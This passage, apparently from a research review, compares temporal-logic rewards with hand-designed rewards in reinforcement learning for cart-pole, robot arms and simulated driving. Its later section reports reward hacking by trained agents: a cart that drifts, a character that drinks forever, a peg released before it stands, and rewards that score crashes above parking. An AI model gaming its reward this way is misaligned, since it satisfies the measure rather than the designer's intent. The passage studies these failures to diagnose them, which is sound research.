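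The setup of an experiment can change a baseline's success rate by more than most of the gaps between HPRS and the expert rewards. In earlier experiments, Aguilar and colleagues also tested a weighted sum with weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.25, but they scored the requirements differently. Policies trained with it reached the target safely in none of the cart-pole episodes and 6% of the lunar lander episodes, compared with 78% and 91% in 2025. The researchers observed that these earlier policies collected reward in a safe area and never tried to pass the obstacle. Success rates for the hand-designed rewards were also higher in 2025, rising from 44% to 78% on the cart-pole and from 50% to 72% on the lander, even though the 2025 policies had less training.

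### Learning speed

Berducci and colleagues conclude from learning curves of the ranking score F that HPRS led to policies that satisfy the task sooner than the other rewards did. They do not report how many steps each reward needed to pass a given score, so the size of the advantage is hard to state.

The walker with obstacles may have learned faster with HPRS. After 3 million steps, it reached the target in 85% of episodes with HPRS and 29% with the hand-designed reward. The researchers attribute the better policies to a more effective learning signal within "the current training budget". Longer training might have narrowed the gap.

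The time limit may also have hurt the expert reward on this task. Aguilar and colleagues had shortened the walker's episodes to 500 steps, and the 2025 experiments kept that limit. The robot trained with the expert reward stayed safe in 84% of episodes, so in most of its failures it didn't arrive in time. A reward designed for longer episodes gives the robot less reason to hurry, whereas the HPRS requirements for this robot include a minimum speed.

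### What the comfort requirements changed

Berducci and colleagues also used HPRS to train policies without any comfort requirements, then measured how often the policies met those requirements anyway. The table shows the average percentage of time the policies met them in the two driving tasks.

| Task | Comfort requirement | Without comfort in the reward | With comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | Near the centre | 33 | 39 |
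| Racing | Above minimum speed | 89 | 48 |
| Racing | Below maximum speed | 36 | 99 |
| Racing | Gentle steering | 8 | 27 |
| Racing | Smooth commands | 32 | 70 |
| Following | Minimum distance | 85 | 55 |
| Following | Maximum distance | 61 | 90 |
| Following | Gentle steering | 15 | 23 |
| Following | Smooth commands | 41 | 78 |

Without the comfort requirements, the racing car drove too fast almost two thirds of the time. Adding them almost eliminated this and made the car's commands much smoother, but it then drove too slowly about half the time. Driving slowly makes it easier to steer gently and stay below the maximum speed, and HPRS penalises it only slightly. If a standing car scores 0 for minimum speed, a car at 1.8 metres per second still scores 0.9, even though it counts as too slow in the test.

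Slow driving may also explain why so many safe cars failed to finish. The longer of the two training tracks is 51.65 metres, and the time limit is 300 steps. Each step lasts a tenth of a second in the 2021 preprint, so a car must average about 1.7 metres per second to complete a lap of that track in time.

Comfort requirements had a mostly positive effect on other robots. The walker kept its body at a comfortable angle 80% of the time on flat ground, up from 33%, and 70% among obstacles, up from 29%. The ant kept its effort within the limit 59% of the time, up from 2%. But neither the ant nor the humanoid held its minimum speed more than 4% of the time, with or without the comfort requirements. The cart-pole and the lunar lander were already comfortable, so the requirements made no real difference there, contrary to the researchers' statement that they had a positive effect in all tasks.

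They also conclude that HPRS improves comfort without reducing safety or success. The ablation can't establish this, because it reports only comfort. To test the claim, they would need to report how often the cars trained without comfort requirements crashed and how often they finished.

Some comfort figures are also hard to reconcile. On flat ground, the walker's four comfort requirements held 93% of the time on average. Since 96% of episodes succeeded, its comfort score should be about 0.9, but the main results give 0.48. Berducci and colleagues do not explain the difference, so the advantage in comfort on seven tasks is somewhat uncertain.

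If the theorem applied exactly, comfort requirements would never make a policy that finishes less often the best one, but they could still influence which of several equally successful policies the car learns. Discounting and differences in the final potential can make comfort count for more than it would under the theorem, and a policy trained for a limited time may not be the best one. The experiments don't separate these explanations.

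### On a real car

Berducci and colleagues ran HPRS policies for both driving tasks on physical F1TENTH cars. During training, they randomly varied the simulation to prepare the policies, including how strongly the car responded to steering commands, its top speed and the noise in its speed sensor. On the real car, a small onboard computer read the sensors and computed new commands ten times per second.

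The racing policy completed a full lap of a narrow, winding 21.25-metre track, and the other policy followed a leading car on a 13.5-metre circuit. The researchers had built both tracks in their laboratory and trained the policies on simulated copies of them. The demonstrations show that the policies worked with real sensors and motors, but they did not test driving on an unfamiliar track.

The evidence is a video and a plot of one successful lap. The researchers do not report how many attempts they made, how often the car hit a wall or how its lap times compared with the simulation. They suggest that gentler steering and smoother commands made the transfer possible. That is plausible, because real motors can't follow abrupt commands, but they do not report a real-world test of a policy trained without comfort requirements.

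On their project page, Berducci and colleagues describe transferring only the HPRS policy to the real cars, and they report no test there of a policy trained with a hand-designed reward. The difference in crashes, 3% of episodes with HPRS against 26% with the expert reward, therefore comes entirely from simulation.

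## Do traffic rules in the reward make a learned driver break fewer rules?

The available experiments don't show that formal traffic rules in the reward make a simulated car break fewer rules than a good hand-designed reward. A 2026 driving model showed the clearest improvement, passing 92.9% of its rule checks before training on rule scores and 97.6% afterwards. But the earlier version had learned by imitating an expert, without any reward. In most of the other studies, the researchers did not count violations, and in several they changed the planner, the inputs or the permitted actions along with the reward.

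### Traffic law in hand-designed rewards

In their 2024 review, Abouelazm and colleagues found that driving rewards covered only a few simple traffic rules. Designers typically reward the car for staying in its lane and penalise it for speeding or following too closely. A few also reward it for respecting the right of way or keeping to the correct lane in a turn. The reviewers found no mechanism for obeying several laws at once, or for relaxing one when the situation requires it. None of the rewards enforced speed limits strictly. The penalty grew with the excess speed, so a car that sped slightly could gain more reward from faster progress than it lost to the penalty.

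One design in the review ranks its goals instead of weighting them, with correct lane changes first, then safety, traffic rules and comfort. No two goals can share a rank, and somebody still has to set a threshold for each goal by hand.

Exceptions to traffic rules are harder to express in a reward than the rules themselves. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists a common penalty for entering the lane of oncoming traffic. If a broken-down lorry blocks the road, a car with this penalty has to choose between waiting and taking the penalty, while a human driver would go round when the other lane is clear. As remedies, Abouelazm and colleagues proposed a rulebook, which ranks rules by priority and allows ties, and a reward machine, which switches between rewards as the driving situation changes.

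A priority order doesn't require formal logic. For cars crossing intersections without traffic lights, *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) ranks broad objectives rather than formulas for particular laws, with safety first, followed by risk, lane keeping, progress and comfort. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) uses similar objectives, sets their weights systematically and adds a term for collision risk. In its experiments, also at intersections without traffic lights, the risk term made learned drivers more cautious in dangerous situations without much loss of progress. Such a reward would be a demanding baseline for formal traffic rules, but the studies of formal rules used simpler baselines or none.

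### Crossing the line to pass an obstacle

Bogdoll, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Informed Reinforcement Learning for Situation-Aware Traffic Rule Exceptions*, built an exception to a traffic rule into the reward. They generated 1,000 scenes in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, each with an object blocking the car's lane somewhere along an 80-metre route. German law generally forbids crossing a solid line but makes an exception for situations like this.

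Their rulebook has three rules: always avoid collisions, always stay in the lane and always stay on the road. They wrote the rules in linear temporal logic (LTL), a relative of STL in which each condition is either true or false. A rule scores −1 if any point of the planned path breaks it and 0 otherwise. All three rules normally have full weight. When the car approaches an obstacle, the collision rule keeps its full weight and the weights of the other two fall to a tenth.

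The penalty for leaving the lane also grows with the distance driven. If its scaling factor is 1, a car that drives 20 metres in the oncoming lane loses 20 points at full weight and 2 points with the rulebook. Finishing the route in the correct lane earns 60 points, so passing the obstacle brings a net gain under either reward. But a car that has never finished the route has never received those 60 points, and waiting behind the obstacle carries no penalty. The rulebook probably helps mainly by reducing the penalty for trying to pass.

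Bogdoll and colleagues trained two learning algorithms on bird's-eye images of the road. DreamerV3 learns to predict how the scene will change and practises on its own predictions, while Rainbow estimates the value of each action directly. When the algorithms controlled acceleration and steering, the task was too hard for both, and adding the rulebook to the reward made no clear difference. The researchers then let DreamerV3 choose only how far to the side the car should move, and a conventional planner turned this choice into a smooth path. With this change, the car got much further and finished more often. Adding the rulebook improved the results again, although the car still failed in some scenes, usually because it returned to its lane too early.

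DreamerV3 made predictions both with and without the planner, so those predictions can't explain the gain from the planner. The reward had a smaller effect, and only when combined with the planner. The researchers trained six models, apparently one for each combination of algorithm, control method and reward, so part of the reward's effect may be due to chance in training.

The experiment also can't show whether rules reduce violations. The comparison reward contained the same three rules without the exception, so every car trained with rules. The researchers measured the distance travelled and a score for finishing the route, but didn't count violations or collisions. A car had to cross the line to succeed, so the experiment tested whether relaxing a rule at the right moment helps a car complete its trip. An engineer could get much the same effect by multiplying an ordinary lane penalty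 by 0.1 near obstacles.

### Seeing a violation before the planner does

Some violations become unavoidable before a planner can detect them. For example, a car may be overtaking a long truck when a no-overtaking sign comes into view. A planner that looks two seconds ahead won't detect the violation until the sign is close, when the car may have no room to move back. Huang, Mair and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning*, tried to solve this problem with a reward based on STL robustness.

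They formalised three German motorway rules:

- Keep a safe distance from the car ahead, and restore it within a set time if another car cuts in.
- Don't drive faster than the traffic to the left, unless that traffic is queuing or moving slowly.
- Stay in the rightmost lane at a no-overtaking sign.

The reward leaves out speed limits because an ordinary planner can reject any path that exceeds them. For a rule this simple, such a filter is more reliable than a reward, which only makes violations less attractive.

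The reward was 10 times the robustness of one rule plus 8 times a hand-written score for progress. Huang and colleagues needed the progress score because a car close to its destination has little time left to collect reward, so arriving would otherwise look worse than being far away. They trained a separate neural network for each rule to estimate the future reward from a given traffic situation. A conventional planner then proposed paths and used the network's estimates to choose between them.

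The test used 100 scenes from highD, a set of drone recordings of traffic on German motorways, with a no-overtaking sign added to each scene. The baseline was the same planner using the rule's current robustness instead of the learned estimates. Both versions used the formal rules, and neither used a hand-designed reward for traffic law, so the comparison tests the value of learning to look ahead.

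With a sign at 300 metres, the baseline began to rate the left lane as worse at the 250-metre mark, and the trained network at about 230. The network's rating also fell earlier for cars further to the left, which need more time to change lanes. But the network received the distance to the sign from 100 metres away, whereas the baseline detected it from only 50. The extra 20 metres of warning could come from this longer range rather than from anything the network learned about the rule.

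For the safe-distance rule, the network marked a wider area behind each vehicle as risky, including parts of the neighbouring lanes. Its ratings for the rule about traffic to the left were unstable, probably because they depend on the movements of several other cars.

This evidence consists entirely of maps of how the network rates positions on the road. Huang and colleagues did not report how often the car broke a rule, collided or reached its destination. Their training curves are mixed. The average reward for the safe-distance rule fell from about 300 to 150 early in training and never recovered. They suggest this may be due to overfitting. Because that reward also includes progress, the curve doesn't show whether the car followed others more closely or advanced less.

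### A speed limit from a verified model

In *Reward Shaping from Hybrid Systems Models in Reinforcement Learning*, Qian and Mitsch trained a car on a hand-designed reward for comparison, which Kapoor and colleagues did not do in their cruise-control experiment. They used LongiControl, a simulator in which the learner controls only the acceleration of a single car and has to drive as fast as the speed limits allow. The limit is 50 km/h for the first 250 metres, 80 km/h from there to 500 metres, 40 km/h from 500 to 750 metres, and 50 km/h after that.

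LongiControl's reward subtracts weighted penalties for driving slowly, using energy, changing acceleration abruptly and speeding. Qian and Mitsch kept the first three penalties and replaced the one for speeding. They started from an existing model of a train protection system. This hybrid systems model combines discrete decisions, such as when to brake, with equations for continuous motion. A theorem prover can establish that a controller following the model never exceeds the limit. Another program then converts the model into a formula for checking each action as the car drives.

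The formula requires full braking when the distance to the next limit is no more than

S = (v² − d²) / 2B + (A/B + 1)(Aε²/2 + vε),

where v is the current speed, d the next limit, A the maximum acceleration, B the maximum braking and ε the time between decisions. The first term is the distance needed to slow down, and the second allows for a delay of one decision. In LongiControl, A and B are both 3 metres per second squared and ε is 0.1 seconds. A car approaching the 40 km/h zone at 80 km/h must therefore brake from about 66 metres before the sign. An ordinary penalty for speeding would begin only at the sign, so the car would have to learn from later penalties that it should have braked earlier.

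Qian and Mitsch included the formula's robustness in the reward only when it was negative, meaning that the car had violated the formula. They left out positive values because robustness is highest well inside the safe range, and rewarding it could teach the car to drive too slowly. They also subtracted 1 for each violation, so that the penalty for breaking the rule would be larger than the other penalties.

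The car trained with this reward reached a stable level after 1,250 epochs, compared with 3,000 for the car trained with the original reward. But training with the original reward also used a learning rate ten times higher. The learning rate sets how much the policy changes at each update, and a rate that is too high or too low can delay convergence, so the cause of the difference is uncertain.

The formal reward did not clearly improve compliance. Some cars trained with it stayed below every limit, but others were still too fast when they entered a slower zone, even though the formula covered this mistake. The researchers conclude that their rewards "generally maintain the level of safety" of hand-tuned ones. They plotted the gap between the car's speed and the limit over five test runs but did not count violations. The proof's guarantee does not extend to a learned driver, because it assumes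 a controller that always follows the model, and a learned driver is only penalized for departing from it.

Qian and Mitsch also tested whether changing the formula would change how the car drives. Their altered formula required the car to match each speed limit by the end of its zone instead of the beginning. With a strengthened penalty for the wrong speed, the car aimed to reach 80 km/h just before the 40 km/h zone and then entered that zone too fast. Two other versions of the reward with the altered formula led to no violations of it. The formula can thus strongly influence driving, but a formula that states the wrong requirement can cause violations of the real one.

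### Reward machines on the motorway

A reward machine can make the reward for speed depend on whether the car is driving safely. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé, 2026) tested this idea in highway-env, a simple motorway simulator. The car observes its own position and speed and those of the four nearest vehicles ahead. It can speed up, slow down, change lanes or do nothing.

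The simulator's original reward has one term for speed and one for collisions. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues also wanted the car to prefer the right lane. They used short STL formulas to detect events, such as 10 steps spent too close to the car ahead, at a speed of 25 or less, or out of the right lane. These events trigger rewards and penalties in the reward machine. They aimed to stop rewarding speed when the car is dangerously close to another vehicle, which a plain sum of speed and collision terms can't do.

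They trained the cars with PPO and tested them in 100 episodes after every 100,000 training steps. The tests used separate formulas that cover 100 steps. One requires the car to drive fast for 15 steps in a row at some point, and another requires it to stay in the right lane for 15 steps in a row. A car can therefore collect few penalties and still fail the test, so the test is more independent than one that reuses the reward.

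Performance improved during training with every combination of rewards and penalties the researchers tried. Changing the penalty for staying out of the right lane changed how often the car satisfied the right-lane formula, as intended. This shows that engineers can adjust the balance between the goals. It doesn't show that the reward machine works better than the original reward, because the researchers give no results for a car trained on the original. They made that comparison only in other tasks. For example, in the largest version of a puzzle where a character must fetch a key and open a door, the average score was 0.98 with the reward machine and 0.20 with the original reward. The original reward in that puzzle is given only for opening the door, so it is a much weaker baseline than a reward that responds to speed at every step.

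*Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (Yan, Cui and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter condition in CARLA. A car that keeps its lane has to stay far enough behind the vehicle ahead to stop even if that vehicle brakes as hard as it can. A car that changes lanes has to keep safe distances from the vehicles in front and behind in both lanes. When the condition holds, the reward is the car's speed divided by the desired speed. Otherwise the reward is zero, even if the gap is only a metre too short.

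Yan and colleagues report that their complete system was both safer and more efficient than the baselines, one of which used a hand-weighted reward for speed and collisions. But the complete system also blocks unsafe actions. For example, if the gap ahead is too short and the other gaps are safe, the car is only allowed to slow down or change lanes. Blocking can prevent violations whatever the reward is, so comparing the complete system with the hand-weighted reward measures the combined effect of the new reward and the blocking. The system also takes the exact positions and speeds of other vehicles from the simulator, so the results don't cover errors in perception.

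### Pass-or-fail scores from the Highway Code

*Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules* (Dagda, Asodia and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed figures on violations. Its vision-language-action model takes a camera image, the state of the car and a navigation instruction as input, and sets the throttle and steering. The researchers first trained the model to imitate an automated expert on about 20,000 images from CARLA, then trained it further with reinforcement learning.

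Three rules formalise parts of the British Highway Code. The car must adapt its speed to the road, the weather and other road users, keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead, and slow down for pedestrians and cyclists who have priority. A second model, which does not change during training, labels each image with facts such as "wet road" or "pedestrian crossing".

For every image, the driving model proposes four actions. A simple formula for vehicle motion predicts where each would take the car a moment later, and a program checks the result against the rules. A rule scores +1 if the action satisfies it, −1 if the action violates it and 0 if the rule does not apply. The reward is the average score of the rules that apply, plus a small bonus for the share satisfied, minus the squared difference between the action and the expert's action.

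These scores measure only whether an action satisfies a rule, whereas robustness also measures by how much. The penalty is the same for exceeding the safe speed by 1 km/h as by 40 km/h, so a model driving far too fast does not improve its score by slowing down a little. It also does not improve its score by satisfying a rule with a larger margin, so the scores do not reward driving ever more slowly.

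A parked car satisfies all three rules, and the reward has no term for reaching a destination or driving smoothly. The imitation penalty encourages the model to keep moving as the expert does, but it rarely outweighs a rule. If three rules apply, correcting one violation adds about 0.68 to the reward, which exceeds the added penalty unless the throttle has to differ from the expert's by more than about 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1. If only one rule applies, correcting a violation adds 2.05, more than any change in throttle alone could subtract.

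Dagda and colleagues tested the model on about 3,600 new images, with three random seeds for each of three similar training algorithms. The best algorithm raised the share of passed checks from 92.9% to 97.6%, and the other two did almost as well. The imitation-trained model never slowed down when somebody else had priority, but it always did after training with the best algorithm. The average score rose from 0.92 to 1.00 for safe speed, but only from 0.75 to 0.80 for following distance.

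Part of this gain may come from better imitation. The imitation penalty uses the same expert actions as the first stage of training, and the average throttle error fell from 47% to 19% during the second stage. A fairer baseline would have been a model that continued training with the imitation penalty alone. The researchers came closer to that comparison by removing one rule at a time from the reward. The table shows how often the model then violated each rule, in per cent.

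| Rule removed from the reward | Priority | Safe speed | Following distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 0.1 | 5.9 |
| Priority | 6.1 | 0.2 | 5.5 |
| Safe speed | 5.4 | 0.2 | 5.7 |
| Following distance | 4.4 | 0.1 | 8.0 |

Violations of the following-distance rule rose from 5.9% to 8.0% when the researchers removed that rule from the reward, but stayed below 6% when they removed a different rule. This is the best evidence in these driving studies that putting a rule in the reward reduces violations of it, although the reduction is only about two percentage points.

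Violations of the priority rule rose to 5.4% when Dagda and colleagues removed the speed rule and to 4.4% when they removed the distance rule, although the priority rule was still in the reward. Removing the priority rule itself raised them only slightly further, to 6.1%. These results are harder to explain if, as the paper says, each rule mainly teaches the behaviour it describes. All three rules usually require slowing down, so practice with one may help with another.

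The tests used the same checks as the reward, including the second model's description of each image. If that model overlooks a pedestrian, the priority rule doesn't apply and the tests record no violation. The share of passed speed checks rose most on icy roads, from 43.6% to 100%, but the researchers say they collected their data in clear and rainy weather, so the model may have mislabeled wet roads as icy.

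### The price in speed and completed trips

In Qian and Mitsch's experiment, all the cars trained with the formal rewards generally stayed further below the speed limit than the car trained with the original reward. They also scored worse on the original reward, which penalises slow driving. Some of them still broke a limit, so driving more slowly did not reliably ensure compliance.

Dagda and colleagues found a similar pattern. On straight roads, the model from the best algorithm braked in 38.7% of cases and accelerated in 4%, while the models from the other two braked in about 30% and accelerated in about 10%. The best model also obeyed the priority rule every time, but its overall pass rate was only 0.2 percentage points higher. The researchers tested all the models on recorded images, so nobody knows whether the additional braking would have delayed a trip, prevented a collision or caused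 a rear-end one.

In Bogdoll and colleagues' experiment, the car made more progress because the reward allowed it to cross a line. A car behind an obstacle never arrives if it follows every rule strictly, so a low number of violations can be a sign of failure. An evaluation has to count permitted exceptions separately from real violations and report both with the share of completed trips.

Among the driving experiments that included a baseline trained on a hand-designed reward, only the race-track comparison by Berducci and colleagues gives figures for both crashes and completed trips. The formal requirements made crashes much rarer and barely changed how many laps were completed, but the track had no traffic rules.

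## What unintended behaviours did each kind of reward produce?

Both kinds of reward led to unintended behaviour, and the evidence doesn't show which did so more often. A hand-designed reward can let a cart drift while it balances a pole, and a robot trained with a temporal-logic reward often let go of a peg before the peg could stand. The only two systematic searches for such flaws covered hand-designed rewards. Researchers noticed the other cases while testing something else.

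Reward hacking occurs when a learner collects a high reward in a way its designer did not intend. Li and colleagues gave this problem as a reason for writing rewards in temporal logic. Kapoor and colleagues wrote in 2020 that researchers had already used temporal logic to address it, a claim the cases only partly support.

### A cart that drifts

In the cart-pole task, a learner pushes a cart left or right to keep a hinged pole upright. Balakrishnan and Deshmukh trained one controller on their BHNR reward and another on a common hand-designed reward. The hand-designed reward is 1 for every step in which the pole is within 12 degrees of upright and the cart is within 2 units of the centre, and −10 for every other step.

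Episodes last at most 500 steps, so a cart that starts at the centre and drifts sideways by less than 0.004 units per step never reaches the limit and gets the same reward as a cart that stands still. Balakrishnan and Deshmukh write that trained controllers typically drift like this. They call it reward hacking, because gradual drift could be unsafe in a real machine.

Their formula was

G( F(|v| < 0.01) ∧ |θ| < 2° ∧ |x| < 0.5 ),

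where G means "always", F means "eventually", v is the cart's velocity, θ the pole's angle and x the cart's position. The cart may move to correct the pole, but it has to keep coming almost to rest. They computed the reward over windows of 15 steps, so the cart had to slow down soon to earn a high reward.

The formula also tightens the limits on angle and position. Balakrishnan and Deshmukh had argued against tightening them in the hand-designed reward because this would leave too few rewarded states and lengthen training. The tighter position limit alone would reduce the fastest drift a cart could sustain for a whole episode to a quarter of what it was, so any improvement might come from the tighter limits rather than from "eventually".

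It is unknown whether the cart drifted less under the controller trained on the formula than under the one trained on the hand-designed reward. The learning curves show that the formula-trained controller balanced the pole for longer early in training, but they plot only episode duration and reward. An episode in which the cart drifts within the limits lasts as long as one in which it stands still. Balakrishnan and Deshmukh did not report either cart's speed or position, and they did not try adding a small speed penalty to the hand-designed reward.

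### Driving rewards that favour a crash

Knox and colleagues looked for flaws in published driving rewards without training a driving agent. They devised eight sanity checks and applied them to rewards from 19 publications, ten of which they examined in detail. Some publications left out information that certain checks need, so the totals differ between checks.

| Finding | Rewards |
|---|---|
| Prefers a crash halfway to staying parked | 7 of 9 |
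| Accepts more crashes than a drunk teenager causes | 9 of 9 |
| Pays for a way of driving, not only for the outcome | 13 of 19 |
| Leaves out something that matters | 10 of 10 |

The check on crash rates finds how often a car can crash before driving has a lower average return than staying parked. Suppose a reward gives a return of 100 for completing a 10-kilometre trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for crashing halfway. Although this correctly ranks parking above crashing, a car that completes one trip in three and crashes on the other two has an average return of 0, the same as a parked car. It crashes twice in 20 kilometres, or once every 10 kilometres. To lower that break-even rate to one crash every million kilometres, the return for a crash would have to be about −10 million.

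Under the most cautious of the nine rewards, a driver would be acceptable even if they crashed about 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues estimate drunk 16- and 17-year-olds do. Knox and colleagues acknowledge the objection that a very large penalty for crashing could teach a car never to move. They suggest starting from a better policy, or starting with a small penalty and raising it as the car improves.

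Reward terms for driving style can also cause unintended behaviour. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. In one publication, cars in a racing game took poor lines through bends because their reward kept them near the centre of the track. None of the eight publications in the detailed group that used such terms offered a guarantee that the terms would leave the best policy unchanged, as potential-based shaping does.

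Knox and colleagues found no driving reward with a catastrophic loophole, such as one that lets a car circle forever to collect the same progress reward. They suspect that designers had noticed such behaviour during trial and error and removed it, so the published rewards may look safer than their first drafts did.

These checks show which behaviour a reward scores highly, but not how a trained car behaves. A car may crash because its reward penalises crashes too little or because it has learned badly. Only three of the eight publications reported the return, which would help to distinguish these causes.

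A logic-derived reward can fail the same test. Take the formula "eventually within 50 metres of the destination, and always clear of other vehicles", with both margins in metres. A car parked 10 kilometres away has a robustness of −9,950. A car that drives halfway and then hits another vehicle, overlapping it by a metre, has margins of −4,950 and −1. Its robustness is the lower of the two, −4,950, so the crash scores higher than staying parked. The formula correctly classifies both cases as violations, but robustness ranks them by the size of the largest shortfall, not its seriousness. To reverse the order, an engineer would have to weight the margins so that the one-metre overlap counted for more than the parked car's shortfall of 9,950 metres.

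### What trial and error leaves behind

Trial and error removes only the faults that a designer notices. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) tested the method in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* by asking 30 people to design a reward for a small puzzle. All had done research with reinforcement learning or passed a course that covered it in depth.

The puzzle is a grid with food in one corner and water in another. A character has 200 steps and should go without being hungry for as many of them as possible. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. The participants set four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They also chose the learning algorithm and its settings.

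Booth and colleagues then calculated the best policy for each submitted reward in all 12 arrangements of food and water. Of the 30 rewards, 25 led to the right behaviour when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 did when they were in opposite corners. A poor learning algorithm can't explain these failures, because the researchers computed the best policy directly.

One participant gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither. The best policy under these rewards is to stand at the water and drink forever, although their ranking of the states looks sensible. Drinking earns 0.3 at nearly every step, while walking to the food risks thirst and repeated rewards of −1 on the way back. Most participants (83%) chose rewards by judging how good each state was, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over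 time.

Participants also fitted their rewards to one algorithm. Of the 22 who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easier arrangements, 15 had earlier tried a reward that did clearly better than their submission with at least one of three standard algorithms. The criterion for "clearly better" was lenient, since a difference of 20,000 steps without hunger, 2% of the maximum, was enough. In one case, DDQN, a common algorithm for choosing among a few actions, achieved about 138,000 steps without hunger over 5,000 training episodes with a reward the participant abandoned, but about 1,000 with the one they submitted.

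In a larger computer experiment, Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 rewards by how well a simple learner did with each. When they lowered the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked the rewards again, the two rankings were almost unrelated (correlation 0.07). A hand-designed baseline may therefore do badly in a comparison because its designer tuned it for other settings.

All these results come from one grid puzzle, and nobody has repeated the study with people writing formulas. Logic-derived rewards can also depend on the algorithm, as the TLTL reward appears to do.

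### A cart that stops at the first target

Gómez Ruiz and colleagues gave a cart-pole controller a harder task. The cart had to visit region A, left of centre, then move to region B on the right and stay there, with the pole upright throughout. A reward machine assigned a reward of 1 per step at first, 2 once the cart had reached A, and 10 in B.

Some of the trained policies went to A and stayed there. Their return was around 800 per episode, while policies that completed the task earned around 3,000. The reward therefore favoured the intended behaviour by a wide margin, even after discounting. With 450 steps left, at the discount factor used in training, staying at A is worth about 200 and reaching B after another 100 steps is worth about 480. The policies probably stayed because a cart that has just learned to balance may drop the pole when it tries to leave, which ends the episode and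 all further reward.

The researchers then described the unwanted behaviour in a formula:

F[100, 200] G[0, 300] (x < 0).

The temporal-logic formula is true if, starting at some point between steps 100 and 200, the cart stays left of the centre for 300 steps. The reward machine ended any episode in which this happened. Ten policies were trained without this rule and ten with it. All ten trained with the rule reached a return of about 3,000.

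This is the clearest case in which a formula removed an unintended behaviour, and the researchers measured the result over repeated training runs. But they knew what the formula should describe because they had seen the cart get stuck. They also chose the values 100, 200 and 300 by hand, and an engineer could program the same rule without STL. It is unclear why the rule worked so well, since the formula can't become true before step 400 and a stuck cart therefore loses at most the last 100 steps of a 500-step episode.

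### A peg released too soon

In LiftPegUpright, a robot arm has to stand up a peg lying on a table. ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.tabletop.lift_peg_upright* counts an attempt as successful if the peg is within 0.08 radians (4.6 degrees) of upright and its centre is at the right height, even if the gripper is still holding the peg.

Atasever and colleagues trained a robot on this task with formulas derived from a video of a person. These formulas also required the robot to release the peg. The table shows the percentage of episodes in which each policy passed the benchmark's test.

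| Reward | At some point | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Video2STL | 59 | 5 |
| Benchmark's dense reward | 98 | 47 |
| Text2Reward | 97 | 50 |

Atasever and colleagues attribute the failure to the threshold for "upright", which their program had set at 15.9 degrees of tilt by fitting it to successful robot trajectories. The peg is 24 centimetres long and 5 wide, so it falls over if it leans on one edge by more than arctan(2.5/12), or 11.8 degrees. A peg leaning at 14 degrees still counted as upright, and a robot that let go of it satisfied that part of the formula just before the peg fell.

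One of the candidate formulas suggests another gap. It requires the peg to be upright, then released, and then still, but it doesn't require the peg to be upright when it comes to rest. A peg that fell over after release and lay still on the table would therefore satisfy it. If this formula survived the filtering, correcting the tolerance would not have closed the gap. The formula should have required the peg to be released and to stay upright from then on.

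The other two policies may not have solved the intended task either. The benchmark's test doesn't distinguish a free-standing peg from one held in the gripper, and Atasever and colleagues don't report how many pegs stood unaided. The benchmark's description requires only an upright peg on the table, so holding the peg may not count as unintended. The person in the video let go of the peg, but only the formulas included that step.

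### Sorting the cases by cause

Knox and colleagues propose identifying loopholes by comparing the return for the unwanted behaviour with the return for the same trajectory, changed as little as possible to correct it. If the unwanted version has the higher return, the reward is flawed. By this test, drinking forever results from a flaw in the reward, while stopping at A is mainly a failure of learning. The drifting cart gets exactly the same return as the stationary one, so the reward leaves out something its designer cared about.

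| Cause | Hand-designed rewards | Logic-derived rewards |
|---|---|---|
| A requirement left out | Cart drifts | Peg need not stay upright after release |
| A wrong threshold or weight | Crash scores higher than parking | Leaning peg counts as upright |
| A reward worth collecting repeatedly | Character drinks forever | Cart collects 2 per step at A |
| A weak optimiser | Reward works with one algorithm and fails with another | Cart never tries B; TLTL policies stay safe but idle |

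The cart at A appears twice because the repeated reward encouraged stopping, and the algorithm then failed to find the better alternative. Other cases are hard to classify. Baxter's missed gripper timing, for instance, could have come from badly chosen weights or from weak learning.

A formal language can entirely prevent an agent from collecting the same reward repeatedly, but only if the reward is the robustness of the whole episode. The "eventually" operator scores an episode by its best moment, so 300 steps at a target bring no more reward than one. The problem can return when a program converts the formula into a reward at every step, as it did at A. Video2STL avoids this for its long formulas by rewarding each stage only once.

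A reward written in any language can omit a requirement. Formulas and weighted sums are both easy to read as checklists, and Knox and colleagues found the gaps in all ten driving rewards by reading them. Temporal logic has a clearer advantage when the missing requirement concerns order or timing. One short formula can express "upright after release", but a sum of scores for the current state cannot.

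A temporal-logic formula can also contain wrong numbers, but they are easier to find than in a hand-designed reward. An engineer can check a tolerance of 15.9 degrees by measuring the angle at which the peg tips. The hand-designed quadrotor reward puts a weight of 0.0003 on the rate of rotation, which is harder to check because the weight doesn't correspond to anything physical.

Some ways of turning formulas into rewards make learning harder. *Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bases its reward on changes in robustness, and describes how this signal can disappear when an earlier state has fixed the score. For example, if a robot has gone 0.3 deep into an obstacle, the robustness of "always clear" can't rise above −0.3 for the rest of the episode. Later collisions that are no deeper leave the robustness unchanged, so this reward does not discourage them. The method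 therefore adds a penalty proportional to the violation.

Temporal-logic formulas make failed learning easier to notice. Negative robustness at the end of an episode means the robot did not meet the requirement as written. With a hand-designed reward, a reader can recognise a return of 800 as a failure only if they know that 3,000 is possible.

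## How much hand-tuning did logic-derived rewards still need?

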